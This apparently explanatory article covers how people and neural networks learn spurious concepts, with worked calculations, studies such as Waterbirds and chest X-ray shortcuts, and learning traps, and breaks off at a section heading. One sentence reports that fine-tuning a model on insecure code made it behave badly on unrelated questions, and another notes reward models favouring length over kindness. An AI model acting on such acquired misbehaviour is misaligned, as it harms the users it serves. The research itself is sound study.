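# How learners acquire and keep wrong concepts when a spurious pattern fits most of their feedback

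## What it means to learn the wrong concept

A concept, as psychologists and machine-learning researchers use the word, is a rule for sorting things into kinds, such as seabirds and other birds. People and machines learn many of their concepts from examples. An example has features, which are properties the learner can detect, such as the shape of a beak or the colour behind a bird. It often also has a label, which gives the right answer. Labels are one form of feedback, which is any information a learner receives about how good an answer is. Other forms include a mark on an exam and a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply.

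The teacher, rater or designer who gives the feedback wants the learner to acquire a certain rule, the intended concept. The learner usually sees only examples of that rule's results, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. In machine learning, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains, a developer can rarely write down the exact function that turns inputs into the right outputs, so they collect examples of it, and infinitely many other functions fit those examples perfectly. A learner may therefore settle on a wrong concept, a stable rule that gives the intended answer on most examples but for the wrong reason, and so fails on the rest. Such a rule relies on a spurious feature, a property that goes along with the right answer in the training examples but does not make it right.

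### One hundred photographs

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to tell seabirds from land birds and provides 100 correctly labelled photographs. In 95 of them, seabirds appear over water and land birds among trees. The other 5 show a bird against the other kind's background, such as a gull in a wood or a wren in front of a lake. The teacher intends the learner to classify by the bird, but a learner that picks up colour more easily than beak shape may learn to classify by the background instead.

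| Group | Photograph | "Look at the bird" answers | "Look at the background" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 | Seabird over water | Seabird | Seabird |
| The 95 | Land bird on land | Land bird | Land bird |
| The 5 | Seabird on land | Seabird | Land bird (wrong) |
| The 5 | Land bird over water | Land bird | Seabird (wrong) |

The five mismatched photographs are disagreement cases, examples on which the intended concept and the wrong concept give different answers. Only the learner's answers to these five can show which rule the learner has adopted. A learner who uses the background rule still scores 95 out of 100 on the whole set, which many teachers would take for near-mastery.

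The example is a small version of Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.

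Networks trained in the standard way classified every training photograph correctly, including the rare kinds, but still made many errors on new photographs of those kinds. A learner can therefore score perfectly in training and still have the wrong concept. This is probably because a large network can classify most photographs by their background and memorize the exceptions one by one.

### Ignorance, slips and lies

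Unlike a learner who is merely ignorant, a learner with a wrong concept follows a rule. Someone who knows nothing about birds guesses, and gets about half right both among the 95 cases that fit the background rule and among the 5 that don't. Someone who follows the background rule gets all of the 95 right and all of the 5 wrong, and gives the same answers if tested again.

Random mistakes are harder to distinguish from a wrong concept by score alone. A birdwatcher who has the intended concept but slips on one photograph in twenty, from haste or poor light, makes about five errors in 100 photographs, as many as a learner that goes by the background. On average, though, 4.75 of her errors fall among the 95 ordinary photographs and 0.25 among the five disagreement cases, whereas the background rule's errors are all disagreement cases. If five errors landed at random among the 100 photographs,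 the chance of their hitting exactly those five would be about 1 in 75 million. Most of the birdwatcher's slips also disappear if she goes through the photographs several times and takes her most frequent answer for each, while the background rule's errors all remain.

A deliberate falsehood requires a speaker to believe one thing and state another. A guide who knows that the bird in the wood is a gull, but calls it a land bird to win a bet, has the intended concept and could give the right answer as soon as someone called off the bet. A person who identifies birds by the background gives the same wrong answer sincerely, even when offered a prize for accuracy. The two people may give identical answers, so counting errors can't distinguish them. An observer needs other evidence, such as how the answers change when the incentives change. Likewise, a false output from an AI model is not enough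 to establish deception.

### Ambiguous, missing and noisy feedback

Feedback is ambiguous when it fits more than one concept and so gives the learner no basis for choosing between them. Suppose a cook adds lemon and extra salt to a soup, and the guests praise it. Their praise is honest and deserved, but it fits "add lemon" as well as it fits "add salt". The labels on the 95 matching photographs are also ambiguous, although they are all true. Whether feedback is ambiguous depends on which rules are being compared. From the labels on the five disagreement cases, the learner can tell whether to go by the bird or the background, but perhaps not whether to go by the beak or the feet.

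An unlabelled example comes without the right answer. Someone who takes one lesson in mushroom picking and then walks alone through a forest sees hundreds of mushrooms, with nobody there to name them. The walker may guess what each one is, but gets no confirmation. In the bird example, a hundred-and-first photograph with nothing written on the back would be unlabelled.

Noise in feedback can be random or systematic. A tired teacher may mark a wrong sum as right. If such errors are equally likely on any sum, they are random and tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic noise consists of errors in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present. For example, if a teacher unwittingly gives higher marks for neat handwriting, a pupil may reasonably conclude that neatness is what counts. The Waterbirds dataset also contains systematic noise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via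 Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled "waterbird" should be labelled "landbird". Because the error applies to whole species, a learner that reproduced the labels faithfully would misclassify those birds every time.

### How people train a model

In training by labels, people collect examples with known answers and the model produces its own answer to each. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answer lies from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average loss small. For n examples that average is

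L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)],

where θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for the i-th photograph, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss on one example. The formula contains no term for the reason behind an answer. Two sets of parameters that produce the same outputs on the training photographs have the same loss, whichever part of the picture they depend on.

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single right answer to serve as a label, so developers of language models ask people to compare responses. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater has marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on such pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. A pair doesn't include the rater's reasons, so if the preferred letter is both kinder and longer, the choice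 fits both "be kind" and "be long".

In the other common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the human judgements to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A wrong concept can enter at either stage. If the reward model has learned to score length instead of kindness, further training will make the language model's letters longer.

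A wrong concept may do little damage until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the examples a learner meets differ from those it was trained on. The background rule was right 95 times in 100, but it will be wrong nearly every time if the next batch of photographs comes from a gull colony in an inland wood.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease from photoacoustic images, which are made by sending light pulses into tissue and recording the resulting sound waves. The images came from two devices of the same model, and the researchers varied how strongly device and diagnosis were correlated in the training and test data. Networks trained with a moderate correlation did well on test data that preserved or strengthened it, and steadily worse as it weakened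 and then reversed. Networks trained without the correlation performed about equally well across all the test sets. When device and diagnosis coincided perfectly in training, the networks' predictions depended on the device alone.

### Tanks and chest X-rays

Writers on AI often illustrate the problem with a story, probably a legend, about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no primary source for the story. It traces it to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the 1960s that a network had only picked up brightness.

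In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays using methods similar to those of several published systems. Their 408 COVID-positive images came from scientific publications and other online sources, while their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. This is equivalent to the bird example with a matching background in all 100 photographs, so that the training set contains no disagreement cases.

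The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Maps of the regions that most affected the output highlighted the small markers that technicians use to show left and right. To check that the markers affected the output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs too, so the networks may also have used some real signs of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to such signs.

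An earlier study of pneumonia shows how much a learner can gain from a spurious feature that correlates with the right answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients only by hospital system, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from a third system.

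Later accounts of this case also differ from the original study. Bell and Wang write that the pneumonia network learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar account. In the original study, the heatmaps that highlight the token come from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital. It is plausible that the pneumonia network used the same token, but the heatmaps do not show this directly.

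### What counts as spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and they are linked by chance or by some third variable. In Bell and Wang's example, tides and bright nights both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious, but it is stable, and a person could use it to predict the tides fairly well. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply this definition, since they usually work with a fixed set of data and cannot intervene to find out what causes what. In 65 works on the subject, Bell and Wang found researchers calling a correlation spurious for four other reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to hold in new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

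Whether a feature is relevant is a judgement that depends on what the designer has asked for. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shows an angler posing with a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the possible labels include "tench" but not "angler". Similarly, the background of a bird photograph shows habitat, which is real evidence about species and which ornithologists use in the field. It is spurious in the 100 photographs because the teacher wants a rule about the bird.

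Stability is a less objective standard than it sounds, because no useful correlation holds in every conceivable set of data, so somebody has to choose which changes a rule should survive. Human reasoning is also an uncertain standard, because visual perception varies between cultures and designers sometimes want a system to do better than people. Harm depends on social values. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's screening tool for job applicants, which ranked women's résumés lower after training on résumés that came mostly from men.

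Formal definitions still depend on judgement. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and a spurious correlation as the association between the two in the training set. That association means the attribute does predict the label in the training set, so the definition makes sense only if "non-predictive" refers to the task as the designer understands it, or to data from somewhere else.

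A concept can also be wrong in one sense but not in another. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to associate portable scans with pneumonia. Since many hospitals follow this practice, the rule might stay accurate on new data and still be of little use to a doctor who wants to know what is in the lungs.

Cancer pathology has a similar problem. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 press release from the University of Warwick, describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples. Models that predict mutations in the gene BRAF from microscope images may rely on signs of microsatellite instability, another tumour property that often occurs alongside BRAF mutations. This association is biological, not an accident of data collection, but accuracy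 fell substantially when the researchers tested models within subgroups, such as only tumours with that instability. The association might be enough for a rough forecast across a mixed group of patients, but a doctor deciding whether to give a particular patient a drug that targets BRAF needs to know about the mutation itself.

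## Why a spurious pattern wins when several concepts fit

The labels on the 100 photographs fit many rules, so which one the learner adopts depends on something besides the data, such as a preference for short rules, the anatomy of an eye or the layout of a neural network. Machine-learning researchers call this the learner's inductive bias.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) retells a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows. Either way it makes no errors on the book, but without outside help it typically learns to follow the arrows.

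When several models do equally well in training but behave differently in later use, researchers call the task underspecified. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing in 2022 that this happens throughout machine learning. Underspecification makes it possible to learn a wrong concept, but to explain why learners so often do, we also need to know which rules their biases favour.

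### A calculation with the photographs

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a starting probability, then multiplies it by the probability that the rule assigns to the observed labels. A common choice is to halve the starting probability for each extra bit (one yes-or-no choice) needed to write the rule down. "Water means seabird" takes fewer bits than the intended rule about beaks, feet and plumage. If the difference were 20 bits, for example, the learner would consider the water rule 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the intended one before seeing any labels.

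Suppose also that the learner assumes 10% of labels are wrong, at random. On a matching photograph both rules predict the same label and give it a probability of 0.9, so the 95 matching photographs leave the odds exactly where they were. On a correctly labelled disagreement case, the intended concept gives the label a probability of 0.9 and the background rule gives it 0.1. Each such case therefore shifts the odds by a factor of nine, or log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits. After k of them, the background rule's lead in bits is

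20 − 3.17 × k.

The five disagreement cases among the 100 photographs supply 15.9 bits of evidence against the background rule. That rule still leads by 4.1 bits, or odds of about 18 to 1, so the learner treats the five cases as labelling mistakes. This is reasonable, because the learner expected about ten mistakes in 100 labels and the background rule implies only five. Seven cases would supply 22.2 bits, enough to put the correct concept ahead. At five per hundred, the learner needs about 140 photographs to see seven.

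The result depends heavily on how much label error the learner assumes. If it assumed that 5% of labels were wrong, each disagreement case would provide 4.25 bits of evidence for the intended concept, and five cases would be enough to make it switch. A learner that estimated the error rate from the labels, starting with every rate equally likely, would also switch, because the intended concept explains all 100 labels, which gives it an advantage of about 26 bits. The wrong concept wins in the original calculation because the learner fixed its assumed error rate in advance.

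### When raters follow the background too

So far every disagreement case has carried the right label. Now suppose that the raters also glance at the background, and that in a fraction q of disagreement cases they give the label it suggests. Those labels count against the intended concept by 3.17 bits each, so the average net evidence per case is

(1 − q) × 3.17 − q × 3.17 = (1 − 2q) × 3.17 bits.

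If a fraction d of all examples are disagreement cases, the intended concept draws level after about

N = 20 / [d × (1 − 2q) × 3.17]

examples. With d at 5%, as in the photographs, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of disagreement cases where raters follow the background (q) | Net evidence per case | Disagreement cases needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.54 bits | about 8 | about 160 |
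| 0.25 | 1.58 bits | about 13 | about 250 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 bits | about 32 | about 630 |
| 0.45 | 0.32 bits | about 63 | about 1,260 |
| 0.49 | 0.06 bits | about 315 | about 6,300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| 0.6 | −0.63 bits | no number suffices | no number suffices |

When q is below 0.5, more examples of the same kind eventually correct the wrong concept, though sometimes very slowly. At 0.5 the labels on disagreement cases carry no net information, and above 0.5 each new case on average strengthens the wrong concept. Correction also fails when d is zero, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, where the source of the image matched the diagnosis perfectly. An observer could easily mistake slow correction for none. After 5,000 examples, learners with q at 0.49 and at 0.5 would most likely both still hold the wrong concept, though only the first would eventually lose it with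 more examples.

### Does a neural network count bits?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that this type of calculation predicts which feature a network will use, even though a network doesn't list rules and compare their lengths. They add the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples. The first number is fixed, while the second grows with N. In the bird example, the background rule takes 20 fewer bits to describe but needs 0.16 more bits of correction per photograph, so its total is smaller only up to about 126 photographs, between the sixth and seventh disagreement case.

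Marty and colleagues tested this with networks that had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the colour of each digit as a spurious feature. They estimated a feature's description length from the excess error a network accumulates while learning it, so in practice a feature with a short description is one that can be learned from few examples. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks shifted from relying on one feature to relying on another. Predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 across their configurations, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch.

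More data did not always help. In a second set of experiments, each image also carried a small watermark from a large bank of patterns. The watermark predicted the label very well in training, but networks needed many examples to learn it. They relied on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark as the data grew. The preference for easily learned rules that had favoured colour over shape also kept networks using shape until they had enough data to learn the watermark.

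### Simplicity bias

Researchers call a network's tendency to find simple rules its simplicity bias, and for years they mostly described it as an advantage, because simple rules often work on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes with it. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

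In one experiment, researchers gave networks one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. They then tested which features a trained network used by shuffling some of them among the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the network's ranking of the examples intact, but shuffling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. A second experiment used images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go by.

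In these two experiments every feature was perfectly reliable, so the networks could ignore the complex ones without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues therefore added noise to the simple feature until it could give only 95% accuracy, the same as the background rule in the bird example, and left the complex features perfect. The networks still relied on the simple one. They scored about 95% on new data and between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, probably because they had memorized many of the exceptions. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%, so they had both the capacity and the data to learn a better rule.

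These datasets are artificial, and the effect is not always so extreme. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the simple features were informative only for certain subgroups of examples. Networks used the simple features for those subgroups but kept some ability to classify by the complex features, rather like a decision tree with several levels.

### How an easy feature starves a hard one

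Simplicity bias describes the outcome of training a network, and gradient starvation is one mechanism that produces it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory.

Suppose a model classifies the bird photographs using one weight for the background and one for the bird. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, which under the standard loss is one minus the probability the model gives to the right label. At the start the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so each photograph pushes each weight up or down with a strength of 0.5. All 100 photographs push the bird weight up, for a total of 50. For the background weight, 95 push up and 5 push down, for a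 net 45. If the two features were equally easy to extract, the bird weight would grow faster.

Suppose instead that the background is much easier to extract, so its weight grows first. It stops growing when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on matching photographs and 0.05 on the other five, because the two groups then push it equally hard in opposite directions (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75). The total push on the bird weight has by then fallen from 50 to 9.5, because learning the background has removed most of the error that would have taught the network to use the bird. Half of the 9.5 comes from the five mismatched photographs, and a network large enough to memorize them can remove most of the remaining push.

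Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified model of a very wide network. They also trained an ordinary network on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. It scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, far worse than guessing. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0%.

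That contrast somewhat overstates the role of starvation. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the training labels only 75% of the time, less often than colour does. Any learner trying to predict those labels would use colour. The experiment on photographs of celebrities is closer to the bird example. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training set, where blond men made up 0.85% of about 162,000 images. An ordinary network classified hair colour correctly in 94.6% of test images overall, but in only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the group where it did worst.

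### Predictive features and available features

A learner can rely on the background even when the bird predicts the labels better, so a feature's reliability can't be the only thing that determines whether the learner uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right training label, from its availability, which is how easily the learner can extract it from the input.

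*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a horse, exhibited in Germany in the early 20th century, that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary body language. As long as the trainer knew the answer, the trainer's posture predicted it about as well as the sum itself did, and was presumably much easier for a horse to use.

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and a competing feature was right at most 90% of the time. They made the competing feature more available by amplifying it. When the two were equally predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks relied on it too heavily even when it was less predictive. When the competing feature was amplified 64-fold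 and was right 85% of the time, this bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little bias.

Under several approximations, a theorem in the same work shows that a wide two-layer network with a common type of non-linear unit is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a measure of its predictivity. Since μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size, which may be very small near the threshold.

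In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its area. Hermann and colleagues showed a network pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. They then trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal learner. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved that accuracy.

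*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the right answer, so the two properties are not fully independent in practice. A strong accidental pattern may therefore have two advantages, being right more often and being quicker to learn.

### Slow correction in networks

Learning a spurious feature first can suppress the correct feature, which a network might otherwise eventually learn from exceptions that keep generating error. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a case simple enough for proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example is a string of bits, and the right answer depends on whether the first two bits differ, so neither of them is useful alone. The third bit agrees with the answer in all but a small fraction of examples. They proved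 that a two-layer network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast, and that the growth of this feature then suppresses the feature that combines the first two bits.

The outcome depends on the share of disagreement cases. If it shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to zero on disagreement cases. This happens even with about as much training as the network would need to learn the right rule if the third bit were uninformative. If the share stays constant, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the right rule, but it keeps the spurious one in a separate group of units.

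Under some conditions, a strong spurious pattern even helps. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest of the five numbers was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the model ever got all 2,048 test examples right, and all of these examples were disagreement cases.

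| Share of training examples where the spurious feature gives the right answer | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 33% of runs succeed | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang's explanation extends the starvation calculation. Once the easy feature handles the ordinary examples, those examples produce almost no error, so the exceptions dominate the training signal. At 90%, the signal from exceptions should be at least nine times as strong as that from ordinary examples, and they measured ratios of roughly 9 in the one-layer networks and 17 in the two-layer ones. This signal was often enough to reorganise the larger networks, but the smaller ones kept following the spurious rule for all 15,000 passes through the data.

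The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Under stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 larger networks found the right rule at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. The larger networks also failed in every run when the spurious feature was useless, which suggests that the task is very hard to learn from scratch and that learning the easy rule first helped them find the right one. Most importantly, every exception in this experiment had the right label, so q in the Bayesian calculation was zero, the most favourable case for correction.

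### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, can give a capable model a wrong concept. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appeared. It had no training examples in which this pattern and the review's actual sentiment disagreed.

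The spurious feature can be broader than a single word. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, including requests for personal advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets this as the same kind of error, in which the model picks up a hidden trait that happens to accompany the training examples, though other interpretations are possible.

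*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses, DPO uses preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad. The paper tested each method on three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious pattern. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%. It omits two instruction-following tasks on which no method averaged above 14%.

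| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain an irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: right answers contain an irrelevant word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
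| Questions about a document: right answers come from late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: the good response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In most rows, moving from 10% to 90% made little difference. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the researchers scored only whether the answer was correct. A model that learned to put the word "number" into every solution would lose no marks for it. The large losses occurred where the spurious pattern conflicted with the right answer, most clearly where the model learned to reply "no answer" to questions that had one.

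Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, with DPO and KTO ahead in mathematics and SFT ahead on documents. Those gaps are already present at 10%, so they don't show which method best resists spurious patterns. The training settings also differed. SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one at 0.000005. SFT probably changed the models more, which could account for both its largest gains and its largest losses.

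### Does pretraining already supply the right concept?

A large pretrained model has processed many examples involving birds, arithmetic and restaurant reviews before anyone fine-tunes it, so it might need almost no extra bits to encode the intended concept instead of the spurious one. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining does reduce the number of extra bits. If it cut the gap in the bird example from 20 bits to 6, two correctly labelled cases where the concepts disagree would be enough for the model to favour the intended one.

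There is good evidence that networks often represent the intended concept even when they don't use it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took image classifiers that relied on backgrounds and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, on a small set of images in which background and label were not correlated. The retrained models relied mainly on the foreground object, so the earlier layers must already have encoded it. The models also matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), the retraining works by turning down a separate group of units that carries the spurious feature, which is consistent with the separate groups that LaBonte and Muthukumar found.

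The same experiment also shows the limit of the objection. These classifiers still used the background after ordinary training, and a set of examples without the correlation changed that. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still favoured available backgrounds. Pretraining may reduce the bits needed to encode the spurious feature as well as the intended concept, and the learner's choice depends on the difference between them. If the two never disagree in the fine-tuning data, as with the filtered restaurant reviews, even a one-bit difference is enough to determine which one is learned.

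Sometimes the intended concept is also poorly represented or hard to isolate. The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) implies that ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that removing a spurious feature from a pretrained representation is difficult even when the feature is known.

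In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) offer preliminary evidence that fine-tuning itself adds some of a language model's reliance on spurious features. They subtracted each model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, split the difference into ordered components and discarded those at the tail end. On a dataset of online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by the spurious feature by up to a factor of five. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the task did not require the spurious feature.

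A good starting point doesn't protect a model from systematic noise either. Suppose pretraining reverses the gap in the bird example, so that the intended concept starts 20 bits ahead. If raters follow the background in 60% of the cases where the two concepts disagree, each such case reduces that lead by an average of 0.63 bits, and the learner will switch to the wrong concept after about 630 examples in total.

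## Rules that keep away the evidence against them

The learners described so far received full feedback, meaning they were told the right answer for every training example, whatever they answered. Outside the classroom, feedback is often contingent, meaning the learner receives it only after taking a certain action, such as approaching an object. For example, a person who never orders mussels gets no evidence about whether they would like them.

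When feedback is contingent on the learner's choices, a wrong concept can last because it leads the learner to avoid the experiences that would correct it. Psychologists call such a belief a learning trap. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which people readily fell into one such trap, even when the researchers changed the task to help them avoid it.

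### A game with bees

Each participant plays a beekeeper who meets cartoon bees one at a time and either approaches each bee for honey or avoids it. The bees vary in body pattern, antennae, legs and wings, each of which has two values. Two of these four features determine which bees are dangerous. For example, a bee might be dangerous only if it has both spots and antennae. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one loses 3. A participant who avoids a bee earns nothing and doesn't find out which kind it was.

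| Bee | Result of approaching | Intended concept: "avoid spots with antennae" | Wrong concept: "avoid spots" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no antennae | +1 | Approach | Approach |
| Stripes, antennae | +1 | Approach | Approach |
| Spots, no antennae | +1 | Approach | Avoid (misses a point) |
| Spots, antennae | −3 | Avoid | Avoid |

If the four types are equally common, the intended concept earns (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 points a trial. "Avoid spots" earns (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Approaching every bee earns (1 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0, the same as avoiding every bee.

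A new player usually starts by approaching most bees and soon gets stung by one with spots and antennae. The sting fits three rules: "spots are dangerous", "antennae are dangerous" and "the combination is dangerous". If the player settles on spots, they approach only striped bees from then on and never get stung again, because all striped bees are friendly. The disagreement cases, spotted bees without antennae, make up a quarter of all bees, five times the share of disagreement cases among the bird photographs. But the player never sees what happens when someone approaches one, so their share of the player's feedback is zero. At that share, no number of examples could correct the wrong concept in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

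Learners also feel successful when they use the wrong concept. It earns them half a point a trial, whereas approaching everything earned them nothing, and a run of successes tends to make people more certain. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis write in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (2024) that people who followed a one-feature rule were typically convinced they had mastered the task.

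A single approach to a spotted bee without antennae would settle the question, and it is usually worth the risk. Let p be the player's estimate of the chance that such a bee is dangerous, and n the number of them still to come. If the bee is friendly, the player can earn n points in total from this one and the rest. If it is dangerous, the player loses 3 points once and avoids the others. The test is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × n is greater than 3 × p, which means when

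p < n / (n + 3).

If 20 such bees are still to come, the player should try one unless they are more than 87% sure it will sting. If only one is left, a 25% chance of a sting is enough to justify avoiding it. A player who is trapped early must therefore be very sure of the rule, undervalue future gains, or not have noticed that spotted bees come in two kinds.

Budiono and colleagues report that in the 2018 experiments with contingent feedback, about 20% of participants learned the intended concept and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. Most people with full feedback learned the intended concept. FORRT's replication database entry, *The limits of learning*, lists two replications and one reproduction of the study. Two of the three succeeded, including a 2023 repeat of the first experiment, and one had mixed results.

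### Bad luck and narrow attention

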